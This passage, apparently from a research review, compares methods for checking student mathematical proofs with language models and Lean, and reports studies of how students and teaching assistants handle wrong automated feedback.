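LeanTutor, the Berkeley group's earlier system, follows the student's reasoning more closely. It turns each sentence into a tactic, a Lean command that applies a particular rule. If the student's step 4 became a command to combine two divisors that share no factor, Lean would require a proof that 4 and 6 share no factor, and the step would fail. But the model then has to find the right command for every sentence, whereas LeanSide only has to state the claim.

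Patel and colleagues tested LeanTutor with GPT-4o-mini on basic facts of arithmetic, such as a + b = b + a. They wrote 150 correct proofs in two styles and made 146 incorrect ones by deleting a step near the end. They compared translation with and without a reference solution, and compared translating one step at a time with translating the whole proof.

| Method | Steps translated correctly | Correct proofs translated in full | Incorrect proofs handled correctly |
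|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 32.9% | 6.7% | 14.4% |
| Step by step, with reference | 56.8% | 18.0% | 30.1% |
| Whole proof | 28.2% | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| Whole proof, with reference | 51.8% | 26.7% | 21.9% |

The first column of percentages covers only steps in correct proofs. The system handled an incorrect proof correctly if it faithfully translated everything before the error and Lean then rejected the faulty step.

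The reference solution helped a great deal, partly because the model copied from it. When the right command appeared nowhere in the reference, the model found it only 32% of the time. Of the wrong commands it chose, 51% came from the reference. The model would therefore translate a student's valid alternative proof less accurately, which can produce a false alarm.

The test for a correct translation was strict, and a proof could fail it and still satisfy Lean. But when the model translated whole proofs with a reference, Lean accepted only 50 of the 150 correct ones. Treating every failure as the student's error would have wrongly flagged two-thirds of the correct proofs. The comparable rate for LeanSide was 27%, since it marked 15 of 56 correct proofs as incomplete, although it used different models and checked different mathematics.

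After a failed step, LeanTutor searches for a way to complete the proof. A model suggests 12 commands, Lean tests them, and the search continues up to eight commands deep. The proof cannot use the theorem the student is trying to prove or any theorem from later in the course. Another model then writes the feedback to the student, using Lean's error message, the next command and a list of six common induction mistakes.

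Two graduate students rated the messages for 21 incorrect proofs from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written them. LeanTutor and GPT-4o-mini on its own both averaged 3.4 for accuracy in identifying the error. LeanTutor's hints were more accurate (3.7 compared with 3.1), and so were its suggested next steps (3.7 compared with 2.8). In this small test, Lean improved the advice on what to do next but not the identification of errors. The scores are inflated because the researchers included only proofs that LeanTutor had translated successfully.

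### Checking blocks in ordinary language

It's possible to get some of the benefits of a formal proof without a full translation into Lean. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a method from Stanford University in which a language model rewrites a proof as a set of blocks. Each block states its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary mathematical language. The model then checks the blocks one at a time, assuming the conclusions of any other blocks they use. In a final call, the model separates real errors from trivial objections and matches them to the original steps.

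For the four-integers proof, one block would contain the premises that 4 and 6 divide the product, the conclusion that 24 divides it, and the student's argument that the two divisors can be multiplied together. The model has to decide whether that argument establishes the conclusion, whereas a prover searching for any proof of the conclusion could miss the student's error.

The method caught an error of this kind in a proof for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof had shown that a certain set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly took this to mean that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the original condition but contains both a positive and a negative number. The two passages were far apart in the proof, but the block put them side by side.

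The researchers ran the method with GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues' set of 200 competition solutions. They repeated each check eight times and flagged a step if any run flagged it. The method and a direct reading by the same model both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the method flagged 28% fewer valid steps per proof. For whole proofs, the method rejected more of the faulty ones than the direct reading did, but its rejections were not consistently more likely to be correct.

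Adding runs raises recall and lowers precision, because each new run can add flags but never remove them. An instructor can therefore choose the number of runs based on whether missed mistakes or false flags matter more.

More errors go undetected in harder proofs. In 100 research papers whose authors later corrected errors, the method missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs. On 16 research-level proofs in which referees had identified 24 errors, a single run with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with 77% precision. Direct reading found 54% with 76% precision, or about three fewer errors.

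The method should help most with long proofs, where a reader has to keep track of many earlier results. The blocks stayed about the same size however long the original proof was. A four-line student proof is already about as short as a block, so the method may help little there. The method takes one call to translate the proof, further calls to compare the translation with the original, one call for each block and one to sort the objections. Eight runs take eight times as many calls, although a system can run many of them at the same time. As with Lean, a bad translation can hide an error or create one.

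### Writing out every step in full

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, goes further and makes the model expand each step into a detailed argument. The model must sort everything the step uses into what the proof has already established (Γ), outside results (Σ) and routine background rules (T). It accepts the step's conclusion a only if

Γ ∪ Σ ⊢ a, using only the rules in T,

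where ⊢ means "implies". For every outside result, the model has to write the exact statement, support it with a proof or a precise source, and check that its conditions hold. The instructions also forbid it to accept a step by substituting a different argument.

Those rules suit step 4 well. To justify the step, the model would have to state a rule for combining two divisors and check the rule's condition that they share no factor greater than 1. The condition fails for 4 and 6. The model could not use the valid proof with 8 and 3 instead, because that is a different argument.

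Every step begins as open. It becomes verified when the expanded argument is complete, or flawed when the model can show a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. The model then re-examines each flaw in case it is a quibble. The system accepts a proof only when every step is verified. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if it resumes work five times in a row without making progress.

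Sun tried the method on 21 research-level proofs written by AI systems, 11 valid and 10 invalid. Sun compared GPT-5.4 reading the whole proof with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which ran the same model and either read the whole proof strictly or went through it one sentence at a time. A rejection counted as right only if the system also identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

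| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 | Right verdicts, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Sun's method was the only one to reject every invalid proof. Compared with reading one sentence at a time, it rejected one more invalid proof but also one more valid one, so both methods judged the same number of proofs correctly. With so few proofs, that difference could easily be chance. Most of the gain over reading the whole proof seems to come from checking the steps separately, which is much simpler than keeping a full record of what each step uses.

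Unstated conventions caused all three failures on valid proofs. In one, specialists assume that a certain kind of group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it, but the general definition doesn't require this. The model did not make this assumption, but it accepted the proof when Sun supplied the problem's conditions and a reference solution. The other two involved a condition that, read literally, allows zeros on the diagonal of a matrix, which would make a later division impossible. Specialists assume that those entries are positive.

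A student would have the same problem if the prompt left out a course convention. Strict checking is less likely to miss an error, but it depends more on what the prompt says about the course.

The comparison is harder to interpret because Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find any flaws or non-trivial gaps. Sun suspects that the model had seen these public problems in training. Another possible explanation is that a strong model with a good prompt doesn't need the elaborate procedure.

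The method is slow by design, since the model writes a long argument for each step, may search the web for sources, and returns to open steps repeatedly. It makes more sense for checking a reference solution before the course begins than for answering a student who is waiting.

### Asking the same model several times

A precaution that takes less work is to have a model judge the same proof several times and combine the verdicts. The rule for combining them determines which kinds of error become less common. Suppose a checker flags 4% of valid steps and misses 10% of wrong ones, and its runs are independent. If the system flags a step whenever at least one of eight runs does, it flags 28% of valid steps and misses almost no wrong ones. If it requires a majority of five runs, it flags fewer than 0.1% of valid steps and misses about 0.9% of wrong ones.

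A majority vote looks excellent in this calculation because the runs are independent, but real runs often share a mistake. Sun's method gave the same verdict on every proof in all three runs, so a vote would still have rejected the three valid proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* describes a test in which GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 seriously flawed competition proofs. Taking a majority of five judgements did not solve the problem, and neither did adding a correct solution to the prompt.

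Voting does help when a model's judgements of the same proof vary. When the researchers used repeated judgements to choose the best of several proofs, the results improved up to about 32 judgements per proof and then levelled off. But often at least one judgement identified a mistake that the others missed, and a majority vote discards that objection. The researchers therefore had the model compare its judgements and select the best one. With GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 46% to 54%, but lowered the share of correct proofs that were accepted from 99% to 91%.

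The same researchers tested whether it helps to judge steps separately and accept a proof only if every step passes. GPT-OSS-120B judged 429 competition proofs, and each judgment was the majority of five votes.

| Way of judging | Correct proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that were correct | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 79% | 74% | 89% |
| Every step must pass | 36% | 89% | 85% |

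These figures imply that the share of flawed proofs the model accepted fell from about 8% to about 1%. But the share of correct proofs it rejected rose from 21% to 64%. Few instructors would accept that tradeoff for feedback to students, since one mistaken objection to any step is enough to reject a proof.

Much of this change may come from greater strictness. When GPT-OSS-120B read whole proofs under a prompt that required rigorous justification for every step, it accepted only 26% of the correct ones, but 95% of the proofs it accepted were correct. The stricter prompt produced the same kind of trade-off without dividing the proofs into steps. The better results from Stanford suggest that step-by-step checking needs a final stage that discards trivial objections.

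Under the ordinary prompt, each judgement of these proofs took about 12,650 tokens on average, so five took about 63,000 and 32 took about 405,000. A system can run all the judgements at once, so that the student waits only for the slowest one. Judging proofs from a first course should take fewer tokens.

### Separating the diagnosis from the message

In a small formal system, a program that doesn't use a language model can determine whether a step is valid. Yasir and colleagues used such a program to label the steps in their propositional logic study. A tutor could use the same kind of program to diagnose a student's step, and use a language model only to word the feedback.

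The program would store the exercise as a solution graph. Each point in the graph is a set of statements the student could have proved, and each arrow is a rule that adds one more statement. For a student who knows "A and B" and "if A then C" and wants to prove C, arrows lead from the starting point to A and to B, and from A to C, but none leads to "not B".

If the student infers B, the program would classify the step as valid but unhelpful. If the student infers "not B", it would classify the step as one that no rule permits. The model would receive this diagnosis and write a comment to fit it, without having to compare the student's step with the expected one. That comparison seems to have caused many of the false alarms in the logic study.

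If the graph were correct and the step were recorded exactly, the diagnosis would have no false alarms or missed errors, and looking up a step would take almost no time. The message could still be wrong, because a model may explain an error incorrectly even when it is told that the step is invalid. Similarly, LeanSide's messages often failed to describe a fault that Lean had correctly detected. If the graph also recorded which rule the student had misused, the model would have less to infer.

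The approach works because propositional logic has few rules and the student enters each step as a formula. A proof about four consecutive integers has no such short list of permitted steps, and a student writing in sentences can justify the same claim in many ways. An instructor could still check parts of the proof exactly, for example by verifying the arithmetic or searching for counterexamples. For step 4, a program that tried small numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 would immediately find the counterexample 12, provided that a person or another program had first identified the rule the student was using.

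## What students and teaching assistants do with wrong feedback

Some wrong comments will reach students whatever checks a system uses. A false alarm on step 2 of the four-integers proof could make a student drop a valid argument. If the feedback misses the error in step 4, the student may go on believing that any number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24. A comment that places the error in step 3 sends the student to repair a correct line.

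Experiments have measured the harm from missed errors and false alarms, but with short answers about computer code instead of proofs. The only evidence on feedback that puts an error in the wrong place is a few observations of students using LeanSide. None of these studies followed students long enough to see whether a false alarm makes them give up a valid method for good, so that harm is still an inference.

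### Experiments with planted errors

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied students in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The students described in plain English what pieces of Python code do. An automatic grader, which was not a language model, marked each description right or wrong and showed sample answers. For four of the questions, the researchers set the grader to accept every answer to two and reject every answer to the other two. Students then answered slightly altered versions of all the questions without feedback.

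The analysis covers 29 students whom a researcher interviewed about each verdict and 36 who took an online survey alone. The table gives the estimated chance that a student answered the altered question correctly.

| First answer and verdict | Interview | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, marked wrong | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Wrong answer, marked right (missed error) | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| Right answer, marked right | 67.1% | 67.0% |
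| Right answer, marked wrong (false alarm) | 61.7% | 36.3% |

Missed errors did harm in both settings, largely because students didn't notice them. When the grader rejected a wrong answer, students agreed about three-quarters of the time. When it accepted a wrong answer, they realised their mistake only 37% of the time in interviews and 20% in the survey, although the sample answers were on the screen. Many skipped the samples after a positive mark. Others read them and decided that their answer was similar enough.

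Stronger students were no better protected from wrong feedback. In the survey, students expecting an A noticed errors that the feedback had missed less often than other students did (18% compared with 28%). A missed error cut their chance of answering the later question correctly from 45% to 19%, and cut the other students' chance from 24% to 11%.

False alarms did measurable harm only in the survey, where they mostly made students' wording worse. Of the 23 later answers that were wrong after a false alarm, 22 still showed that the student understood the code. One student concluded from a false alarm that the phrase "from list x" was unnecessary, then got the later question wrong because the answer didn't name the input. A student writing a proof could similarly delete a reason that the marker wants to see.

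Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that interviewees avoided this harm because they had to explain their thinking after each verdict. That is plausible, but students chose between the interview and the survey, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers could also set the verdicts but not the students' answers, so they had to rely on a statistical model to separate the effect of a wrong verdict from the effect of not knowing the material.

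In a later experiment closer to mathematics, Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and made planned factual errors (*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, 2025). The 177 participants could use an online textbook and a search engine, and were offered a small payment for reporting problems. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who saw errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group that saw none. The drop was larger among people who knew less statistics beforehand.

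These scores come from practice problems during the session, so they don't show how long the harm lasted. The chatbot also gave wrong explanations to people still learning a topic, whereas a student who has written a proof at least has an argument to compare with the feedback.

### How students used LeanSide's feedback

The students in the LeanSide sessions were much better at recognising wrong feedback. Guo and colleagues found that these students agreed with experts on 91% of accurate feedback and 99% of inaccurate feedback. The students usually decided by checking the disputed step themselves. One said that it is "much easier to decide if one step is correct" than to be sure of a whole proof.

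The conditions favoured careful reading. The students knew they were testing a tool, and a researcher asked them after every round whether the feedback was accurate. They could also see how LeanSide had interpreted each step. The 91% may look better than it is, because most of the accurate feedback on these proofs consisted of green marks on valid steps. Students could agree with nearly all of those marks and still reject many correct warnings.

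Students submitted 137 proofs for 50 problems. Excluding the last submission for each problem leaves 87 rounds of feedback that a student acted on. According to the paper, 52 rounds led to progress and 25 left the student stuck or heading the wrong way. After the other 11, the student resubmitted the same proof or added detail for the system's benefit. These counts add up to 88, but the paper's percentages fit 51, 25 and 11, so the 52 is probably an error.

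Clear, accurate error messages were the most common source of progress, helping in 23 revisions. Students who got stuck had usually received accurate feedback too, but in 16 of the 25 unsuccessful revisions they could not make sense of it. In seven, they had no overall plan for the proof. In the other two, they followed a misleading message or misunderstood an accurate one.

When students thought a warning was mistaken, they resubmitted the proof, spelled out the step, or stopped once they were confident the step was right. So false alarms in these sessions mostly slowed students down. But some students wrote a true textbook fact that LeanSide could not verify, and the warning misled them into thinking the fact was false.

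LeanSide could also flag the wrong step. If it misread an early step, it might fail to verify a later step that depended on the early one, and the student would then work on the later step. Guo and colleagues name this as one reason students got stuck, but don't count how often it happened. Students looked at flagged steps first and paid less attention to green ones. Three times they didn't notice that LeanSide had misread a step, and each time their next revision made no progress.

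One student at first dismissed a correct warning after misreading a search result. The student had written the norm of a matrix Q, a measure of its size, and LeanSide flagged the operation as undefined. The student searched for whether a non-square matrix can have a norm, saw an AI-generated summary that began "Yes, you can", and read no further. LeanSide's message about the next step stated that a matrix cannot equal a single number. This led the student to reread the summary, which went on to name particular kinds of norm. The first warning was correct because the student had not specified which norm they meant.

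The student could check the second message immediately, so it made up for the first. If LeanSide had reported only the first error, the student might well have kept the faulty step.

### A proof tutor in a discrete mathematics course

In the discrete mathematics tutor study, students used such feedback for weeks without a researcher beside them. Chen and colleagues gave them two tools, the proof reviewer that highlights passages and a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They reported the study in 2025 and again, with a revised analysis, in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026).

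Neither paper measures how often the proof reviewer was right. The 2026 paper reports that two people audited 80 chatbot sessions to check whether the chatbot had followed its instruction to withhold answers. They found that it had in every session, although the 2025 paper describes students obtaining solutions by asking repeatedly. Because the study doesn't label comments as correct or incorrect, it can show whether access to the tools helped, but not what effect the wrong comments had.

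The researchers randomly divided 155 volunteers into two groups. One group got the tools after the first midterm exam, and the other got them after the second. Withdrawals left 148 students, 73 with early access and 75 without.

While only the first group had access to the tools, it averaged 99.64 on homework, compared with 96.55 for the other group. Adjusted for earlier homework, the difference was 2.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 5.09). The difference largely disappeared once both groups had access. The groups' exam scores did not differ significantly at any point.

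The second midterm provides the only comparison between students who had the tools and students who didn't, because by the third midterm both groups had access, one for longer than the other. On the second midterm, the early-access group scored 2.32 points lower, and the reported p-value of 0.134 implies a 95% interval from roughly 5.4 points lower to 0.7 points higher. This result is consistent with a modest harm but not with much of a benefit.

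Homework can improve without better exam results because the reviewer, which had the instructors' solutions in its prompt, responds to the proof the student is about to submit. A student who fixes each highlighted passage will hand in a better proof, even if they couldn't have found the faults alone.

Students who had less confidence in their own ability tended to use the chatbot and the proof reviewer more (correlations of −0.34 and −0.30), as did those who scored lower on the second midterm (−0.31 and −0.22). These struggling students are probably also the least able to tell when a comment is wrong. Others used the tools to confirm work they already believed was right. Four of the 19 students interviewed described the tutor as a "sanity check", and students who use it this way are especially likely to overlook an error it misses.

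Random assignment gives fairly good evidence that access to the two tools together raised homework marks. Students could also use other resources, so the effect is on top of any help they already had. The evidence about each tool separately is much weaker, because students chose how much to use them. Students who used the chatbot more scored lower on the third midterm, even after adjusting for confidence and the previous exam, while use of the proof reviewer had no detectable association with scores. Chen and colleagues caution that the chatbot result may arise because struggling students use the chatbot more and also do worse in exams.

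The 2025 paper linked use of the proof reviewer to better final exam results among less confident students, while the 2026 paper analyses only the midterms. A pattern that appeared before one exam but not before another is weak evidence that the reviewer helped.

Students significantly improved their proofs using feedback from another course tool, but they trusted the tool less than a human grader (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2024, *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing*). In a related study by the same team, students with the tool wrote proofs that scored 11% better than those of students without it, yet only about half were satisfied. The tool used a language model to identify which part of the mark scheme a proof failed to meet, then gave the student a comment that people had written in advance (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026, *The Effect of Transparency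 on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*). Such a comment can still be the wrong one for the proof, but it won't contain invented mathematics.

### How teaching assistants ranked the comments

Teaching assistants can catch some wrong comments before students see them, if they find the model's drafts worth using. After the Princeton grading comparison, Mahinpei and colleagues recruited 13 other assistants who had worked on the course. For each part of a student's answer, they ranked the comments without knowing who had written them. They could also rank writing a new comment as an option. The table shows how often each option came first.

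| Assistants who had commented | Rankings | o3-mini first | Graduate first | Undergraduate first | New comment first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 52 | | | 60 |
| Graduate only | 31 | 10 | 13 | | 8 |
| Undergraduate only | 101 | 33 | | 44 | 24 |
| Both | 81 | 28 | 25 | 15 | 13 |

When all four options were available, assistants ranked o3-mini's comment first most often. But they also ranked it last 23 times out of 81, so they tended to find it either very useful or not useful at all. Its average rank was 2.46, slightly worse than the graduates' 2.35 and better than the undergraduates' 2.69.

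The assistants' reasons explain the split. When work had major errors, they liked the detail and considered the model's comment a good starting point, but they thought the comment was too long when the work was mostly right. This probably also explains the first row, since an assistant who leaves no comment has often found nothing to correct.

The ranking does not measure accuracy. A long, confident comment about the wrong step could still rank first if the teaching assistant didn't check it against the proof. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend using the model to draft feedback that teaching assistants can quickly shorten, change or discard, and having people assign the marks.

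### Does human review catch the mistakes?

Human review worked smoothly in a UK classroom trial. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), tutors checked every message that LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, drafted for pupils. They flagged factual mistakes in five of 3,617 drafts. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3 before sending the message. But the count includes only mistakes that the tutors noticed, and a short message about school mathematics is much easier to check than a comment on a proof.

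Reviewers do less well when a wrong suggestion influences their judgement. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested this with tutoring decisions, giving some participants an AI label for each case. When the label was wrong, experienced tutors were wrong 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5% of the time. Participants who saw no AI labels made significantly fewer of these mistakes.

Reviewers may be especially bad at correcting grading that is too strict. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which teachers were more likely to accept a mark that was too low if they believed an AI had given it. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the resulting gap in grading fairness was 22% larger than when the same mark was labelled as a teacher's. The label made no significant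 difference when marks were too generous. This matters for proofs because o3-mini's usual fault at Princeton was being too strict, and a reviewer who defers to the model would not correct that.

Teaching assistants may do better if they read the proof before they see the model's comment. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints about incorrect solutions. About 45% of the hints in the baseline group identified none of the mistakes, compared with 25% for students who had AI help from the start and 12.5% for those who wrote their own hint first and then revised it with AI help. The participants were students, so the result may not carry over to trained markers, but reading the proof first is easy to try.

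Full review also removes the main advantage of automatic feedback, which is speed. A course could let students see comments immediately and have assistants check a sample afterwards. The sample should include proofs that the model accepted, since students are unlikely to question those.

### Stated uncertainty and questions

Warning students that feedback may be wrong makes them more cautious but doesn't reliably help them learn. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Because the warning appeared in every reply, it didn't help learners tell which ones to doubt. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors involving logical fallacies, which is encouraging for feedback on proofs,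 but didn't lead learners to consult other sources more.

Orgill and colleagues randomly assigned 155 programming students to ordinary automatic grading or to grading with an explanation of how the grader worked and how accurate it had been on earlier answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 and the others at 0.59. The information did not make students significantly more willing to let it grade a test. The study did not examine whether students became better at spotting the grader's mistakes, which would be a better reason to publish its accuracy.

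Uncertainty is more useful when the system identifies the particular step it could not confirm. LeanSide's interpretations help in a similar way, because a student who sees that the system has misread a step has a reason to ignore its verdict on that step. In those sessions, checking that LeanSide had interpreted each step correctly raised students' confidence in a verified proof more than the overall verdict alone did.

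Questions go further by asking students to judge the step themselves. Some evidence suggests that this limits harm. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which high school students practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor restricted to hints. An unrestricted chatbot had reduced learning, and the restriction removed that loss. But the students learned no more than classmates who practised with a textbook and notes.

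The interviews by Li, Hsu and colleagues support the same conclusion, since students who had to explain themselves after a false alarm did about as well later as students whose answers the grader had accepted. However, if the system asks questions only when it suspects a mistake, they cannot correct the errors it misses. For the four-integers proof, the system could ask every student "Why does divisibility by 4 and by 6 give divisibility by 24?", whatever its verdict. A student who tries to answer might find the counterexample 12 even if the model has accepted the step.

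### A way to appeal

Students seem willing to dispute marks given by a machine. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher describes students who challenge the tool's marks long before they would challenge the teacher's. Sometimes the tool had missed work because a screenshot cut off part of the page, and the teacher restored the points. The teacher regrades any contested work by hand.

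Appeals mostly catch false alarms, because few students will contest a verdict that their proof is right. *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (2021) found that students overestimated how often a grader that was about 90% accurate rejected correct answers. Students interviewed by Li, Hsu and colleagues guessed on average that their grader rejected 37% of correct answers and accepted only 11% of wrong ones. Missed errors, which these students thought were rare, harmed them more consistently than false alarms did.

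A low number of complaints is poor evidence that the feedback is accurate. Even with a reporting button beside every verdict, 17 of the 36 students in the survey said they had not reported every error they noticed. Students also often appeal when their answer really is wrong. Those appeals are still worth answering because they reveal misconceptions that a person can then address.

Appeals are most useful to an instructor when several students dispute the same comment. This suggests that the prompt omits a course convention or includes a faulty reference solution, and correcting the prompt can help the whole class.

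### Can a tutor's mistake teach?

Some researchers deliberately expose students to AI errors. The system in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) gave children fluent but wrong answers when they had configured their chatbots poorly. The researchers argue that students need to observe mistakes to learn about them. Those children were learning about AI, but the same argument applies to mathematics, since students must understand why a proof step is valid to refute a bad objection to it.

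Some evidence supports this. In 11 revisions, LeanSide users found their own mistakes because the system had silently corrected them in the version it displayed. In the programming study, students who realised the grader had wrongly accepted their answer had about three times the odds of getting the later question right, compared with those who didn't. Some of that advantage may reflect what they already knew, although the researchers adjusted for expected grades.

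But these benefits depend on noticing the error, and most learners in the planted-error experiments missed it. Those learners did worse than students who received accurate feedback. The learners who know the least are also poorly equipped to check the feedback, so leaving mistakes in a tutor's feedback to help students learn would put much of the risk on these learners.

Instructors can use the exercise without that risk by telling students in advance that a comment is wrong. They could give a class the four-integers proof with the comment that places the error in step 3, and ask students to explain why step 3 is valid and which step fails.
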